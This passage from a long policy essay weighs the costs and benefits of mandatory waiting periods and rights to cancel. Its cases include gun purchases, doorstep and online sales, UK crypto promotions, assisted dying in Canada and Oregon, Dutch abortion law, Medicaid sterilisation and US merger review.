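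Evidence on the effects of laws that allow orders against particular people is more limited than the evidence on waits. Hadah and colleagues cite Kivisto and Phalen (2018), who found lower suicide rates after Connecticut and Indiana introduced early versions of these laws. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* cites work by Gius in which homicides fell in Connecticut while gun homicides rose in Indiana. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence on these orders as inconclusive, but that rating is several years old, and many states had adopted their laws only shortly before it.

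Statewide death rates are a crude way to judge a law that applies to a few hundred or a few thousand people. Researchers can instead follow the people under orders and estimate how many orders it takes to prevent one suicide. They count the later suicides that didn't involve a gun. Only a fraction of attempts by other methods are fatal, so they can use this count to estimate roughly how many attempts there were. They then estimate how many of those who attempted suicide would have used a gun if they still had one, and how many more would have died.

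Suppose 1,000 people under orders later made 100 suicide attempts without a gun. If 25 of those attempts would otherwise have involved a gun and led to 20 more deaths, the orders prevented 20 deaths, or one for every 50 orders. If 50 would have involved a gun, the same calculation gives one for every 25 orders. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many attempts would have involved a gun, which nobody can observe. It also leaves out people whom the orders stopped from making any attempt, and deaths among people who avoided seeking help for fear of losing their guns.

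### Unfinished checks and buyers under 21

The federal background check also lets sales proceed by default. If examiners haven't reached a decision after three business days, the dealer may go ahead with the sale, as *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains. Cases still open at that point often involve incomplete or confusing records, so the rule can let through the buyers who most need a closer look.

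Congress gave examiners more time to check some buyers under 21 in the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022. For all buyers under 21, examiners also ask state and local agencies about juvenile and mental health records. If they find, within three business days, a possible reason to refuse the sale, they have up to ten business days in total to investigate. After that, the sale may go ahead, as with other buyers.

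This works much like merger review. The extra check's weakness is that the records contain only what an agency already knows. A 19-year-old who has never been arrested or treated will pass quickly, however desperate he is.

New Mexico tried to give buyers time to calm down and officials time to finish background checks with a law that took effect in May 2024. Buyers had to wait seven days even if they passed the check at once, and up to 20 days if it was delayed, as Colorado Politics' *Federal judge hears arguments about Colorado’s 3-day gun purchase waiting period* (2026) reports.

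### Comparing and combining them

| | Wait for all buyers | Risk protection order | Extra check under 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly everyone buying from a dealer | People named in a petition, including those who already own guns | Buyers under 21 at licensed dealers |
| Main cases missed | Existing owners, people who plan far ahead, people who buy elsewhere | Anyone whom nobody reports | Young buyers with no relevant record |
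| Burden | A few days' delay for a very large number of people | Loss of guns for months and a court hearing, for a small number | A longer delay for the few whose records raise a question |
| Depends on reporting? | No | Yes, each time | Only on earlier reports that reached the records |

*Gov. Lujan Grisham statement on court ruling against 7-day waiting period* (Office of the Governor of New Mexico, 2025) quotes an appeals judge's estimate that New Mexico's wait would probably save about 37 lives a year. If the wait applied to 100,000 purchases a year, it would save one life for about every 2,700 purchases delayed. If orders save one life per 50 issued, as in the example above, the state would need 1,850 orders a year to save as many people. Orders burden far fewer people for each life saved, but someone would have to notice and report 1,850 people in danger every year in a state of about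 two million.

The burden on each person also differs. An order that takes someone's guns away for a year could be 54 times as burdensome as a week's wait, in which case the two policies would impose the same total burden per life saved. Someone who sees gun ownership as a basic right might put the ratio much higher.

At these figures, the wait looks like a small burden for most buyers compared with its benefit. Hadah and colleagues value each life at $13.7 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure, which makes 37 lives worth about $507 million, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 100,000 delayed purchases. Even if the judge's estimate were ten times too high, the wait would be worthwhile unless it cost the average buyer more than $500.

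A waiting period may harm a few buyers far more than the rest. A woman whose former partner is threatening to kill her may want a gun that night. In the litigation over Maine's wait, the Maine Coalition to End Domestic Violence argued that a gun bought for protection is more likely to be used against the victim. That may be true on average but wrong for a particular woman. RAND noted in 2020 that researchers had studied the effects of gun laws on violence far more than their effects on self-defence, so this harm remains poorly measured.

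A state can use both tools, as California and Illinois do. The wait mostly protects buyers whose risk nobody has noticed, while an order mostly protects people who already own guns and whose families or local police are worried about them. The wait can also give a relative time to ask for an order, but only if the relative knows about the purchase.

### The legal dispute over universality

Courts have recently objected to gun waiting periods for applying to everyone. In August 2025, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held 2–1 in *Ortega v. Grisham* that New Mexico's wait was probably unconstitutional. In the opinion, excerpted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Judge Timothy Tymkovich objected that the law required "no individualized reason" to think a buyer dangerous and allowed no exemption for buyers in physical danger.

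Under the Supreme Court's 2022 test, judges first ask whether the Second Amendment's text covers the regulated conduct. If it does, the government must show that the law is consistent with the country's history of gun regulation; showing that it saves lives is not enough. In 2024, the trial judge in New Mexico found "significant evidence" that waits may reduce gun violence, according to ABC News' *Federal court won't block New Mexico's 7-day waiting period on gun purchases*, but the appeals court reversed his decision.

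Maine's 72-hour wait has had the opposite history. The Piscataquis Observer reports that a trial judge blocked it in February 2025 as "indiscriminate" because it covered all buyers. Two months later the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to restore the law during the appeal. But on 3 April 2026 it ruled for the state in *Beckwith v. Frey*. The court reasoned that the Second Amendment protects keeping and carrying guns, while the wait regulates the earlier step of acquiring them. Bloomberg Government's *US Law Week April 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026) quotes the court's description of the law as a "non-abusive effort" to address a documented problem.

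*Second Amendment Roundup* objects that this reasoning would let a state ban gun sales altogether. That seems too strong, because the First Circuit left challengers free to show that a law is abusive, and a complete ban would surely qualify. The article argues more convincingly that although the Supreme Court has tolerated delays that let officials check something, this does not establish that a state may impose a delay for its own sake.

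Judges who reject cooling-off periods may still accept a wait linked to a check. The Fifth Circuit upheld the longer check for buyers under 21, and in a later case it stressed that the ten-day delay ends automatically (Street, 2026, *The U.S. Fifth Circuit Holds Federal Interstate Handgun Purchase Bans Are Unconstitutional*). If the Supreme Court adopted this distinction, states could delay a buyer whose record raises a question. They could not delay a buyer who has passed the check but is in a suicidal crisis, although that is the use of waits with the strongest evidence.

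The New Mexico ruling took more than a year to affect most buyers. In February 2026, the trial court barred the state from enforcing the wait, but only against the two people who had sued. Its final judgment in August had the same limit, and the governor's office said the law remained in effect for everyone else, according to KANW's *Federal judge rules against New Mexico’s 7-day waiting period for gun purchases* (2026). Gun groups then brought a second case. On 19 November they announced that the state had agreed to stop enforcing the law, according to a statement in JPFO's *New Mexico Agrees to Halt Enforcement of Firearms Purchase Waiting Period* (2026). Five days later, Cam Edwards reported in *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* (2026) that a federal court had halted the law.

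Other waits are also in doubt. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general said he was settling a case by conceding that the state's three-day wait is unconstitutional. In August, a federal judge heard arguments about Colorado's three-day wait, and the challengers' lawyer told him that the first cooling-off wait dated only from the 1990s. Hadah and colleagues' data include state waits from before 1959, although a court may decide that those older laws had a different purpose.

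In August 2026, the challengers in the Maine case asked the Supreme Court to hear it (Murphy, Rowen and Wynosky, 2026, *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*). A coalition of 23 states has supported the challenge, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Joins Coalition of 23 States*. The justices are more likely to take the case because the two appeals courts disagree, but they are not obliged to.

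## Consumer contracts: who uses the right to change their mind

Unlike a suicide, most ordinary purchases can be reversed if the law allows it. Lawmakers have therefore often let consumers sign at once and cancel within a few days, instead of making them wait to sign.

Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, traces American cooling-off periods to an English law of 1964. They were first aimed at door-to-door salesmen. One encyclopedia company's script had the salesman begin by saying that he wasn't a salesman. Supporters of cooling-off periods argued that people feel rude asking a visitor to leave and cannot walk out of their own living room.

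### What the rules cover

| Rule | Main coverage | Main exemptions | Time to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission rule on doorstep sales | Consumer sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home, or $130 or more at temporary premises such as a hotel room | Real estate, insurance and securities; sales made entirely by phone or mail; some emergency repairs | Three business days |
| US Truth in Lending Act | Consumer credit secured on the borrower's main home | Loans to buy or build the home; refinancing with the same lender without new borrowing | Three business days after signing or receiving the required disclosures, whichever is later |
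| EU Consumer Rights Directive | Most goods and services bought online, by phone or by mail, and doorstep sales | Custom-made and perishable goods; hotel and event bookings for set dates; items whose price follows financial markets | 14 days, usually from delivery for goods and from signing for services |

The lending rule also covers many home improvements, because state laws often give builders a claim against a house they have worked on.

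In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to require lenders to disclose their terms at least three days before making such a loan, which would have made borrowers wait before signing. Negotiators from the House and Senate replaced this with a right to cancel after signing, and Sovern notes that they didn't explain why in their report.

### How few buyers cancel

In 2010 Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Two hundred answered questions, and 155 of those said they gave customers a written notice of the right to cancel. Of these, 35 percent said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29 percent said fewer than 1 percent did. Only 3 percent reported a cancellation rate of 10 percent or more.

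Nine in ten businesses refused to take part, and those that did relied on memory of their records. Sovern suspects that sellers who use high-pressure tactics, whose customers may cancel more often, were less willing to answer. But two surveys for the Federal Trade Commission in 1981 had already found little use of its doorstep rule. One covered more than 1,400 consumers, and none of those who had bought something covered by the rule had used it to cancel. In the other, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3 percent of contracts within three days.

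### Content, unaware or reluctant

Many buyers have no reason to cancel; in the consumer survey, 78 percent said they were very satisfied with their purchase. Others discover a problem too late. About 82 percent received the item after the three days had passed, so they had to decide whether to cancel before they could try it. Sovern told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people often don't realise they want to cancel until the time is up (*Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract*, 2014). The EU rule largely avoids this problem for goods by starting the 14 days on delivery.

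Some buyers don't know they can cancel. In Sovern's survey, 53 percent of sellers who gave only a written notice said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. Of the sellers who mentioned it aloud, 43 percent reported that at least 1 percent of customers cancelled, compared with 20 percent of those who didn't.

This second comparison is weaker than it looks. Sovern counted vague answers such as "very few" as cancellation rates of 1 to 5 percent, and all 11 such answers came from sellers who mentioned the right aloud. If those sellers meant less than 1 percent, the 43 percent falls to about 33 percent, and chance could explain the remaining gap. The difference in how many sellers never had a cancellation does not depend on these answers, but the spoken notice may not explain all of it. One seller said he mentioned the right when a customer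 was hesitating, and hesitant customers are presumably more likely to cancel anyway.

Ignorance of the right is not a complete explanation, because 80 percent of buyers in the 1981 survey said the seller had told them about it before they agreed to buy. Most of the small group of dissatisfied buyers did nothing about it. Asked why, 63 percent said they weren't that dissatisfied, 27 percent thought complaining would do no good, and 27 percent didn't want to offend the salesperson. These percentages are rough because there were only 28 people in this group.

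Buyers may also become attached to what they have chosen. In the mug experiment described earlier, people already had the goods, but Sovern cites a study in which merely receiving a restaurant coupon made people prefer that restaurant. A signed contract might have a similar effect before the goods arrive. Hoeppner's *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (2012) argues that the right to cancel can backfire in doorstep sales, because people like to return favours and to act consistently with what they have already done. A buyer might see the chance to cancel as a concession from the salesman, sign in return, and then feel bound by the signature.

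Harrison describes Australian research in which customers with a cooling-off period kept their original choice even when they considered the alternative better. About 30 percent responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. Asking people to confirm a purchase may therefore reveal doubts that they don't express when they only have a right to cancel.

### Whether the right changes how sellers behave

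Few cancellations could also mean that the law is working. If sellers expect misled customers to cancel, they may stop misleading them, and then hardly anyone will need to cancel. Sovern's 2014 article treats low use as a sign that the right has little deterrent effect. But in Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), he said that businesses might be offering better deals or the right might do no good.

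In a 2000 economic analysis that Sovern quotes, Pamaria Rekaiti and Roger Van den Bergh explain when the right to cancel fails to deter sellers from selling poor goods. Some buyers will cancel once they find a better product elsewhere, while others accept what they get. If the second group is large enough, a seller can refund the few who cancel and go on selling poor goods to everyone else.

Suppose a polite salesman sells to 20 of every 100 households and a pushy one to 30, at a profit of $500 a sale. Each cancellation wipes out that profit and costs another $50 in paperwork. The pushy salesman still earns more unless at least ten of his 30 customers cancel. If 2 percent of them cancel, he loses about $330 of his extra $5,000. Sellers pay no fine when a customer cancels, so a right to cancel deters high-pressure selling only if customers cancel nearly as many sales as the pressure added.

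The relevant cancellation rate is the one sellers would face if they were pushy, which no survey of current sellers can measure. At the Federal Trade Commission's hearings in 1971, officials from several states said complaints had fallen sharply after their states introduced a right to cancel. But a Michigan official said that only seven of 68 people who had complained about doorstep sales had tried to cancel in time. Unlike the studies of abortion and gun laws, this testimony did not compare states with and without such laws.

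Many companies also let customers cancel before the law required it. In the 1981 survey of executives, 53 knew what their company's practices had been before the federal rule took effect in 1974, and 81 percent of them said customers could already cancel. For those companies, the rule probably made little difference. Atwell argues that cooling-off periods have lasted because their supporters found new justifications for them, not because the periods solved the original problem.

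More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about cost said that customers' right to change their mind had cost them nothing or very little. The cost is low partly because so few customers use the right.

### Returns and their cost

The EU's right to withdraw also lets buyers inspect what they could not see on a screen. *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (Ben-Shahar and Posner, 2011) weighs this benefit against the value that returned goods lose. It finds a plausible economic case for the right, at least as a default that buyer and seller can agree to change.

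Suppose a pair of shoes bought online doesn't fit. It is worth €10 to the buyer but €80 to the shop, after postage and wear, so returning it leaves the two of them €70 better off in total. If the shoes were engraved with the buyer's name, the shop could hardly resell them, and a return would waste the postage. This is a good reason for the EU's exemption of custom-made goods from the right to withdraw.

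People who never use the right may still pay for it through higher prices. If the shop bears the €20 loss on each of the 20 returned pairs, it loses €400, or €5 for each of the 80 pairs that customers keep, and may raise its prices to match. Because the EU right is compulsory, a buyer who knows her size can't give it up for a discount, as she could under a default rule.

Return rates are a poor measure of regret. Sovern cites an American estimate that returns came to 8.77 percent of retail sales in 2012, well above the cancellation rates that most sellers in his study reported. But this figure includes returns of unwanted gifts and fraudulent returns, and online shoppers may order two sizes intending to send one back. Returns can also harm the environment through extra transport and packaging. In *Cooling‑Off Hot Deals*, Santos Silva and García‑Micó (2024) call for "green sludge", or deliberate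 friction for environmental reasons, in distance sales.

### A day's wait before buying crypto

A right to cancel works badly when the price can change quickly. Suppose a customer buys £1,000 of a cryptocurrency that is equally likely to be worth £1,200 or £800 two weeks later. If she can cancel for a full refund, she will keep it after a rise and return it after a fall. The seller then loses £200 half the time, an average of £100 per sale. The EU exempts purchases of this kind, whose price depends on financial markets, from the right to cancel.

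Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) instead makes people wait before they buy crypto. Its rules took effect in October 2023, although firms could delay introducing the wait until January 2024. Someone investing through a firm for the first time must wait at least 24 hours after asking to see an offer she can act on before the firm can show it to her. An FCA official, quoted in Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors*, said research showed many people regretted "making a hasty decision" about crypto.

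The firm can use the 24-hour wait to check the customer's identity and test whether she understands the risks. If these checks take longer than a day, the FCA's *Financial promotion rules for cryptoassets* (2023) requires no further pause, so the wait adds no delay for some customers. The purchase still goes ahead only if the customer actively agrees to it.

The FCA reviewed a sample of firms in 2024 and found that all of them imposed the wait. But when it ended, several offered no clear choice between continuing and leaving, or made one option more prominent. Some let customers deposit money during the wait without explaining the fee they would have to pay to withdraw it if they changed their minds.

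These findings come from the FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024), which does not report how many people dropped out during the 24 hours. It shows that firms applied the rule, but not that the rule changed anyone's mind. Even a high drop-out rate would be hard to interpret, since some people would leave out of annoyance or buy elsewhere. A trial could test the rule's effect by making some customers wait and letting others continue at once, then comparing how many bought and how many later regretted it.

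The UK rules also require firms to screen customers by testing their knowledge and turning away those who fail, although customers can retake the test. The review found tests in which the correct answer was always by far the longest, or in which customers gained points for claiming to be knowledgeable. A firm earns nothing from a customer it turns away, so it has little reason to make the test difficult. A 24-hour wait is much harder to weaken, because the regulator can check how long the customer waited.

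However, the wait applies only to a customer's first investment with a firm, so she can later buy on impulse through the same account. An experienced investor who switches firms has to wait again.

### Waiting before or cancelling after

A right to cancel is little burden to confident buyers, but it helps only doubters who act on it. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 buyers have good reason to change their minds. If a quarter of them would cancel after signing, and three-quarters would drop out during a wait, the wait helps 40 more people but delays all 1,000. The wait is the better rule only if each extra person helped gains more than 25 times what the delay costs an average buyer. That threshold is £25 for a crypto purchase, where a day's delay might cost £1, and £2,500 for repairs to a leaking roof, where it might cost £100. The shares are invented, but the cost of delay would matter just as much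 with different shares.

Cancelling sales unless the buyer confirms them might help more buyers who have doubts, without delaying the signature. A model law that American consumer advocates drafted in 1970 would have required written confirmation for sales made away from the seller's premises and released buyers who didn't give it. This would help people who are embarrassed to cancel, but it would also cancel purchases that buyers were happy with but forgot to confirm.

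A right to cancel also depends on the seller's cooperation. In the 1960s, before such laws were common, many consumers complained to Philadelphia's fraud prosecutors that sellers had refused to cancel contracts signed only hours earlier. A legal right makes refusal unlawful, but a buyer who has paid a dishonest seller may still struggle to get her money back. If she has to wait before paying, she keeps the money in the meantime.

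Lawmakers can let people sign a contract but postpone any step that is hard to undo until the right to cancel has expired. Max-EuP describes European national laws that range from making the contract effective at once to giving it no effect until the cancellation period ends, and considers the latter best for consumers. Under the similar American lending rule, the lender generally may not pay out the loan, and a builder may not start work, during the three-day cancellation period. This protects homeowners who have second thoughts about a new kitchen, but it also delays those who are sure. A borrower with a genuine financial emergency can waive the right by describing the emergency in a signed statement.

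## Reforms that replaced one wait for all with different rules for different cases

American lending law lets a few borrowers waive a waiting period in an emergency, but everyone else must still wait. Some governments have gone further and replaced a universal wait with rules that vary by case. The most detailed records of such reforms concern assisted dying, where a wait can prevent an irreversible mistake but can also prolong severe suffering.

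### Canada's two routes to an assisted death

In 2016 Canada legalised assisted dying for adults whose suffering was intolerable and whose natural death was "reasonably foreseeable". A patient had to wait ten days after signing the request, unless two practitioners agreed that death or the loss of mental capacity was imminent. In March 2021 Parliament abolished this wait. It also opened assisted dying to people whose death is not foreseeable, but required at least 90 days between the start of their first assessment and the procedure. Practitioners may shorten the 90 days if they have finished the assessments and the patient is about to lose capacity.

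Canada used to make nearly everyone who requested medical assistance in dying wait ten days to reflect. It replaced that wait with a minimum of 90 days for a minority of them, mainly for investigation. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) explains that the extra safeguards for this minority are meant to give the assessment enough time and expertise. They include consulting a specialist, according to *Legislation on Medical Assistance in Dying (MAID)* by Blandi, Tolentino and colleagues (2025).

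Interviews from when the ten-day wait applied suggest why patients wanted it removed. For *How can we improve the experiences of patients and families* (2021), Oczkowski, Crawshaw and colleagues spoke to 21 patients who had qualified for an assisted death and 17 relatives or friends. Some used the time to settle their affairs or reconsider their decision. Others found it agonising, and one man called the ten days "a punishment". The wait also added to some patients' suffering because they had to remain mentally capable until the end and went without pain medication for fear that it would sedate or confuse them.

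### What happened to the requests

Health Canada received reports of 22,535 requests that ended in 2024, although some people made more than one. The percentages below are shares of each route's total.

| Outcome | Death foreseeable | Death not foreseeable | Route not yet assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an assisted death | 15,767 (77%) | 732 (59%) | 0 |
| Died of another cause first | 3,643 (18%) | 64 (5%) | 310 |
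| Found ineligible | 587 (3%) | 321 (26%) | 419 |
| Withdrew the request | 402 (2%) | 116 (9%) | 174 |
| Total | 20,399 | 1,233 | 903 |

In total, 4,017 people died of another cause before they could have an assisted death. The law did not delay most of them, because it no longer required patients whose death was foreseeable to wait. The most common reason, in 1,661 cases, was that the patient had never chosen a date. Health Canada cites research suggesting that approval alone can comfort seriously ill people by giving them a sense of control.

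In 752 other cases, the patient died before both assessments were complete, typically seven days after the request. In 353 cases, some of which may also be among the 752, the request or referral came too late, and the patient typically died four days later. At least half of the patients in each group would therefore have died within the old ten-day period, however quickly the assessors worked.

Practitioners also reported that 107 patients lost the capacity to consent before they died and had not signed a waiver. This waiver, introduced by the 2021 law, lets an approved patient with a foreseeable death agree to the procedure in advance in case they lose capacity before the chosen date. Another 425 requests failed at least partly because the person could not make health decisions, but some of these people may already have lacked capacity when they asked.

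Growth in assisted deaths did not speed up after Parliament abolished the ten-day wait, which suggests that the wait had not been stopping a large share of patients. Among patients with a foreseeable death, the number rose by 36 percent in 2020, 32 percent in 2021 and 29 percent in 2022. This is only a rough test, because the numbers were already growing fast and the pandemic began in the same period. The old rule's exception for urgent cases may help explain the result, since it may already have let many of the sickest patients through.

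### Do the 90 days find doubtful cases?

People whose death was not foreseeable were nearly five times as likely to withdraw as those whose death was. They may have had more doubts, but they also had at least three months to change their minds and were less likely to die first. Across both groups, 46 percent of those who withdrew had accepted another way to relieve their suffering, and 28 percent had decided against an assisted death after learning more about it. A wait would help such people mainly if someone offered them treatment or information during it.

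Withdrawal can serve as a rough sign of doubt. Of the 518 people who withdrew after practitioners had assigned them to a route, only 116 were on the slower one, so by this measure the rule has a sensitivity of about 22 percent. But the other 402 changed their minds without a compulsory wait, which suggests that patients can reconsider if practitioners keep asking. Sixty-eight people withdrew immediately before the procedure, so a final chance to refuse catches some late changes of mind without delaying anyone.

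The rule looks better as a screen for cases that need investigation. Assessors found 26 percent of people on the slower route ineligible, compared with 3 percent on the faster one. The most common reason was that the person's abilities were not in advanced, irreversible decline. However, the assessment revealed this, and a good assessor might have found it in 30 days. The case for a fixed minimum is that it stops a hurried or overly sympathetic assessor from finishing in a week.

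### Exempting patients who cannot wait

Oregon still normally requires patients to wait 15 days between two spoken requests for lethal medication, but since 2020 doctors have been able to waive the wait for patients who are likely to die before it ends.

Oregon's rule adds an exception for urgent cases to a universal wait, and doctors will misapply it in some cases because they often misjudge how long a patient has left. The exception also covers only imminent death. Oregon patients must take the medication themselves, so someone who will soon be unable to swallow or make decisions may lose the option even if they are expected to live another month. Canada's original exception covered loss of capacity as well as death.

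Blandi and colleagues see a related problem in Tuscany, whose 2025 law requires patients to take the drug themselves. Although the rule is meant to prevent haste, it may force people with degenerative brain diseases to act earlier than they would like, while they still can.

Tuscany's procedure takes up to 37 days, or 42 with an extension. Blandi and colleagues argue that time for reflection should be separate from the time officials need, and suggest a week for patients who are not close to death. Separating the two prevents paperwork from using up the patient's time to think. But someone whose application has already taken a month has probably had plenty of time to reconsider, and an extra week would mostly prolong their suffering.

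### The Dutch abortion reform

Until the end of 2022, most women in the Netherlands had to wait five days between discussing an abortion with a doctor and having one. In January 2023 the government replaced this with a period that the woman and her doctor agree on. If she is sure, they can agree that she needs no further time.

France had already dropped its seven-day wait in 2016. The Dutch approach differs by making time for reflection a topic at each consultation. It resembles the optional wait that an official review recommended for Ireland. It also suited Dutch clinics, which already screened for doubt.

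The number of abortions is a poor measure of whether the reform worked. Dutch abortions were already rising before it, and a woman who no longer needs a second visit may find it easier to get an abortion whether or not she has doubts. A better evaluation would record how long each woman and her doctor agreed to wait, how conflicted she was at the first visit, and how she felt about the decision a year or two later. It could compare these results with those in Belgium, which had a six-day wait in 2020.

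It would also need to record disagreements. A doctor may want a woman to take a few more days when she wants none, and if she depends on that doctor, the "agreed" period may be the doctor's choice. Conversely, a woman whose partner is pressing her to have an abortion may insist that she needs no time, and a busy doctor may believe her.

### The 30-day rule for sterilisation

The United States has kept a universal wait for low-income patients who have Medicaid-funded sterilisations. They must normally wait at least 30 days between signing a consent form and having the operation.

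The rule dates from 1978 and is a response to abuse. In 1973 staff at a federally funded clinic in Alabama arranged the sterilisation of two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother could not read and had marked the consent form with an X. The following year a federal judge found that some poor people had agreed to sterilisation under threat of losing welfare benefits.

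The wait causes the most trouble around childbirth, when many women want the operation because they are already in hospital. A woman who signs the form at 37 weeks of pregnancy will usually give birth before the 30 days are over. The rule shortens the wait to 72 hours for premature births and emergency abdominal surgery, but neither exception helps her. She must come back later for a separate operation while caring for a newborn. Privately insured women face no such federal wait.

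Rowlands and Thomas (2020), in *Mandatory Waiting Periods before Abortion and Sterilization*, found very little research on the harms of sterilisation waits. The only documented harm they found was that women could not have the operation after giving birth, and the waiting period was a barrier for low-income women more often than for others. They conclude that the rule now obstructs the groups it was meant to protect.

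The number of unfulfilled requests would still overstate the harm, because some women change their minds and some hospitals have no operating theatre free. Researchers could isolate the effect of the wait by comparing women who gave birth just before their 30 days were up with those who gave birth just after, since a few days' difference is largely luck. If many more women in the second group had the operation, the rule would be the likely reason. They could then ask the women in the first group whether they were glad or sorry.

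The MyDecision trial suggests that the wait also does little to ensure that women understand the operation.

### When the screener is the source of pressure

Targeted review depends on the person who does the screening. A doctor who is pressuring a patient to accept sterilisation is unlikely to record that pressure, so the screening fails in the cases that matter most, even if it works well in all the others.

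A fixed wait avoids this by leaving nothing to the doctor's judgement, and an inspector can check it from two dates on a form. It also stops staff from obtaining consent and operating while a patient can hardly refuse. In *V.C. v. Slovakia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Roma woman whom hospital staff had asked to agree to sterilisation while she was in labour. Slovakia had introduced a 72-hour wait in 2004, after Roma women were widely targeted for sterilisation. Peru adopted the same wait in 1998, after forced sterilisations under President Fujimori.

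A wait helps only if the pressure eases during it. A threat to stop someone's welfare payments is as frightening on day 30 as on day 1. A dishonest clinic can also backdate a consent form. A fixed wait works best when the patient knows that she can withdraw her consent and whom to tell.

Whether the waiting period does more good than harm depends on how common coercion is. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 women who request sterilisation do so under pressure, that the wait lets half of them avoid the operation, and that it also prevents 100 women who want the operation from having it. The rule is worthwhile only if an unwanted sterilisation is more than 20 times as bad as an unfulfilled request. If 100 of the 1,000 are under pressure, it need only be more than twice as bad. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a rule that was justified in 1978 could be unjustified now, and how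 its merits could differ between hospitals.

An independent screener might catch coercion without delaying everyone. In Canada, a relative told Oczkowski and colleagues that she was glad the assessors had sent her out of the room to check that her sister wasn't acting under pressure. In 2024, Canadian practitioners found 45 people ineligible at least partly because their request was not voluntary, about one for every 500 requests. This could mean either that pressure is rare or that assessors seldom detect it.

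### The argument against compulsory waits

Rowlands and Thomas think no law should impose a fixed wait before abortion or sterilisation. They argue mainly that most people have already decided by the time they see a clinician, often after talking to several other people. The clinician must in any case confirm that the patient understands the procedure and is choosing freely, and can offer more time to anyone who seems unsure. A compulsory wait does nothing for the rest and implies that they can't be trusted to make up their own minds.

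This fits the surveys of abortion patients, most of whom were sure of their decision when they arrived. The argument is weaker when the pressure comes from clinicians. Rowlands and Thomas would use clinical guidelines to protect patients from coercion, but a doctor willing to pressure a patient may also ignore a guideline.

Rowlands and Thomas also suggest that waiting may do psychological harm, because people who spend days imagining how they might regret a choice may become anxious and reopen a settled decision. But the supporting studies covered topics such as condom use, organ donation and investments, and none tested a compulsory wait. Rowlands and Thomas acknowledge that one of them offers tentative evidence that careful deliberation reduces regret. Reopening a settled decision isn't always bad, either, since the decision may be mistaken.

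Rowlands and Thomas found only one study that linked a short wait before sterilisation with regret. In Denmark, patients who regretted the operation had typically had it one month after consenting, compared with three months for those who did not. Rowlands and Thomas attribute this to hospital waiting lists, which kept some patients waiting for up to 25 months. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because time on a waiting list is still time to reconsider, and patients with doubts may have dropped off the list before their turn came. But this is a single study, and it did not assign people to wait.

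They make one exception to their general position, advising people in active conflict with a partner to postpone sterilisation. The advice is based on a study that followed women for five years and found that those who had reported substantial conflict beforehand were significantly more likely to seek a reversal. This targeted wait is voluntary and depends on the patient's circumstances, which is an advantage because a woman in a failing marriage may feel certain that she wants no more children and feel differently with a new partner.

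A month's delay would probably not help her much, since a troubled relationship can take years to end. The delay could also harm her if her partner is trying to make her pregnant against her will, because she may then need reliable contraception urgently. A clinician would have to ask what the conflict is about and offer reversible contraception in the meantime.

### Doubt, urgency and controversy

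These rules all sort cases, but few of them sort by doubt.

| Rule | What decides who waits | What this mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Canada since 2021 | Whether death is foreseeable | Urgency, and how much life a mistake would cost |
| Oregon's exemption | Whether the patient is likely to die during the wait | Urgency |
| Dutch abortion law since 2023 | What the woman and her doctor agree | Doubt, if she admits it or the doctor notices |
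| Medicaid sterilisation rule | Who pays for the operation | A history of coercion against poor people |
| Advice of Rowlands and Thomas | Conflict with a partner | The risk that circumstances will change |

Sorting cases by something other than doubt can still be sensible, because the harm from a delay or a mistake also varies from case to case. Ten days is most of the time left for someone with two weeks to live, while someone who might live another 20 years loses far more if the decision is a mistake. Canada's two routes could therefore be justified even if both groups were equally sure.

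In some ways the Canadian rule does the opposite of what a test of doubt would suggest, because the people who must wait longest have often had the most time to think. Of those who received an assisted death on the slower route, 34 percent had lived with their condition for more than ten years, while 47 percent of those on the faster route had been ill for less than a year. This makes the 90 days hard to defend as time for reflection, and supports treating them as time to check whether anything could still relieve the person's suffering.

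Moral controversy has also shaped the rules. Among people who received an assisted death and answered the question, 62 percent of those on the slower route said they had a disability, compared with 32 percent on the faster route. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* briefs ministers for questions about a United Nations committee's view that the slower route discriminates against disabled people and should end. The committee objects to offering these people an assisted death at all, so changing the length of the wait would not resolve its objection.

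Canada has gone further with people whose only condition is a mental illness, and excludes them from assisted death. The government had planned to make them eligible but postponed the change in 2024, after a parliamentary report that the country was not ready. On 7 October 2026 Justice Minister Sean Fraser announced that the change would not go ahead, while acknowledging that there was no "perfect consensus", according to Angelus News' *Canada drops plan to allow euthanasia for mental illness*. A longer assessment might help with the part of the dispute that is about evidence, such as whether psychiatrists can tell which patients will recover, but it would not help people agree on whether the state should offer an assisted death to someone who is not physically ill.

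## Waits imposed on organisations: mergers, drug trials and strikes

Waits before mergers and drug trials give officials time to investigate, and waits in labour disputes give employers and unions time to bargain. Waits imposed on organisations are seldom meant to change anyone's mind. US law often combines a short wait for everyone with a longer delay for selected cases, and some proposals for AI releases are similar.

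### How merger review works

Before 1976, American companies could complete a merger before officials had examined it properly. Even if the government later proved in court that the merger was illegal, judges were often unwilling to undo it. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act now requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing most large deals. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* describes the procedure:

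1. Both companies file a form with information about themselves, the deal and their industry.
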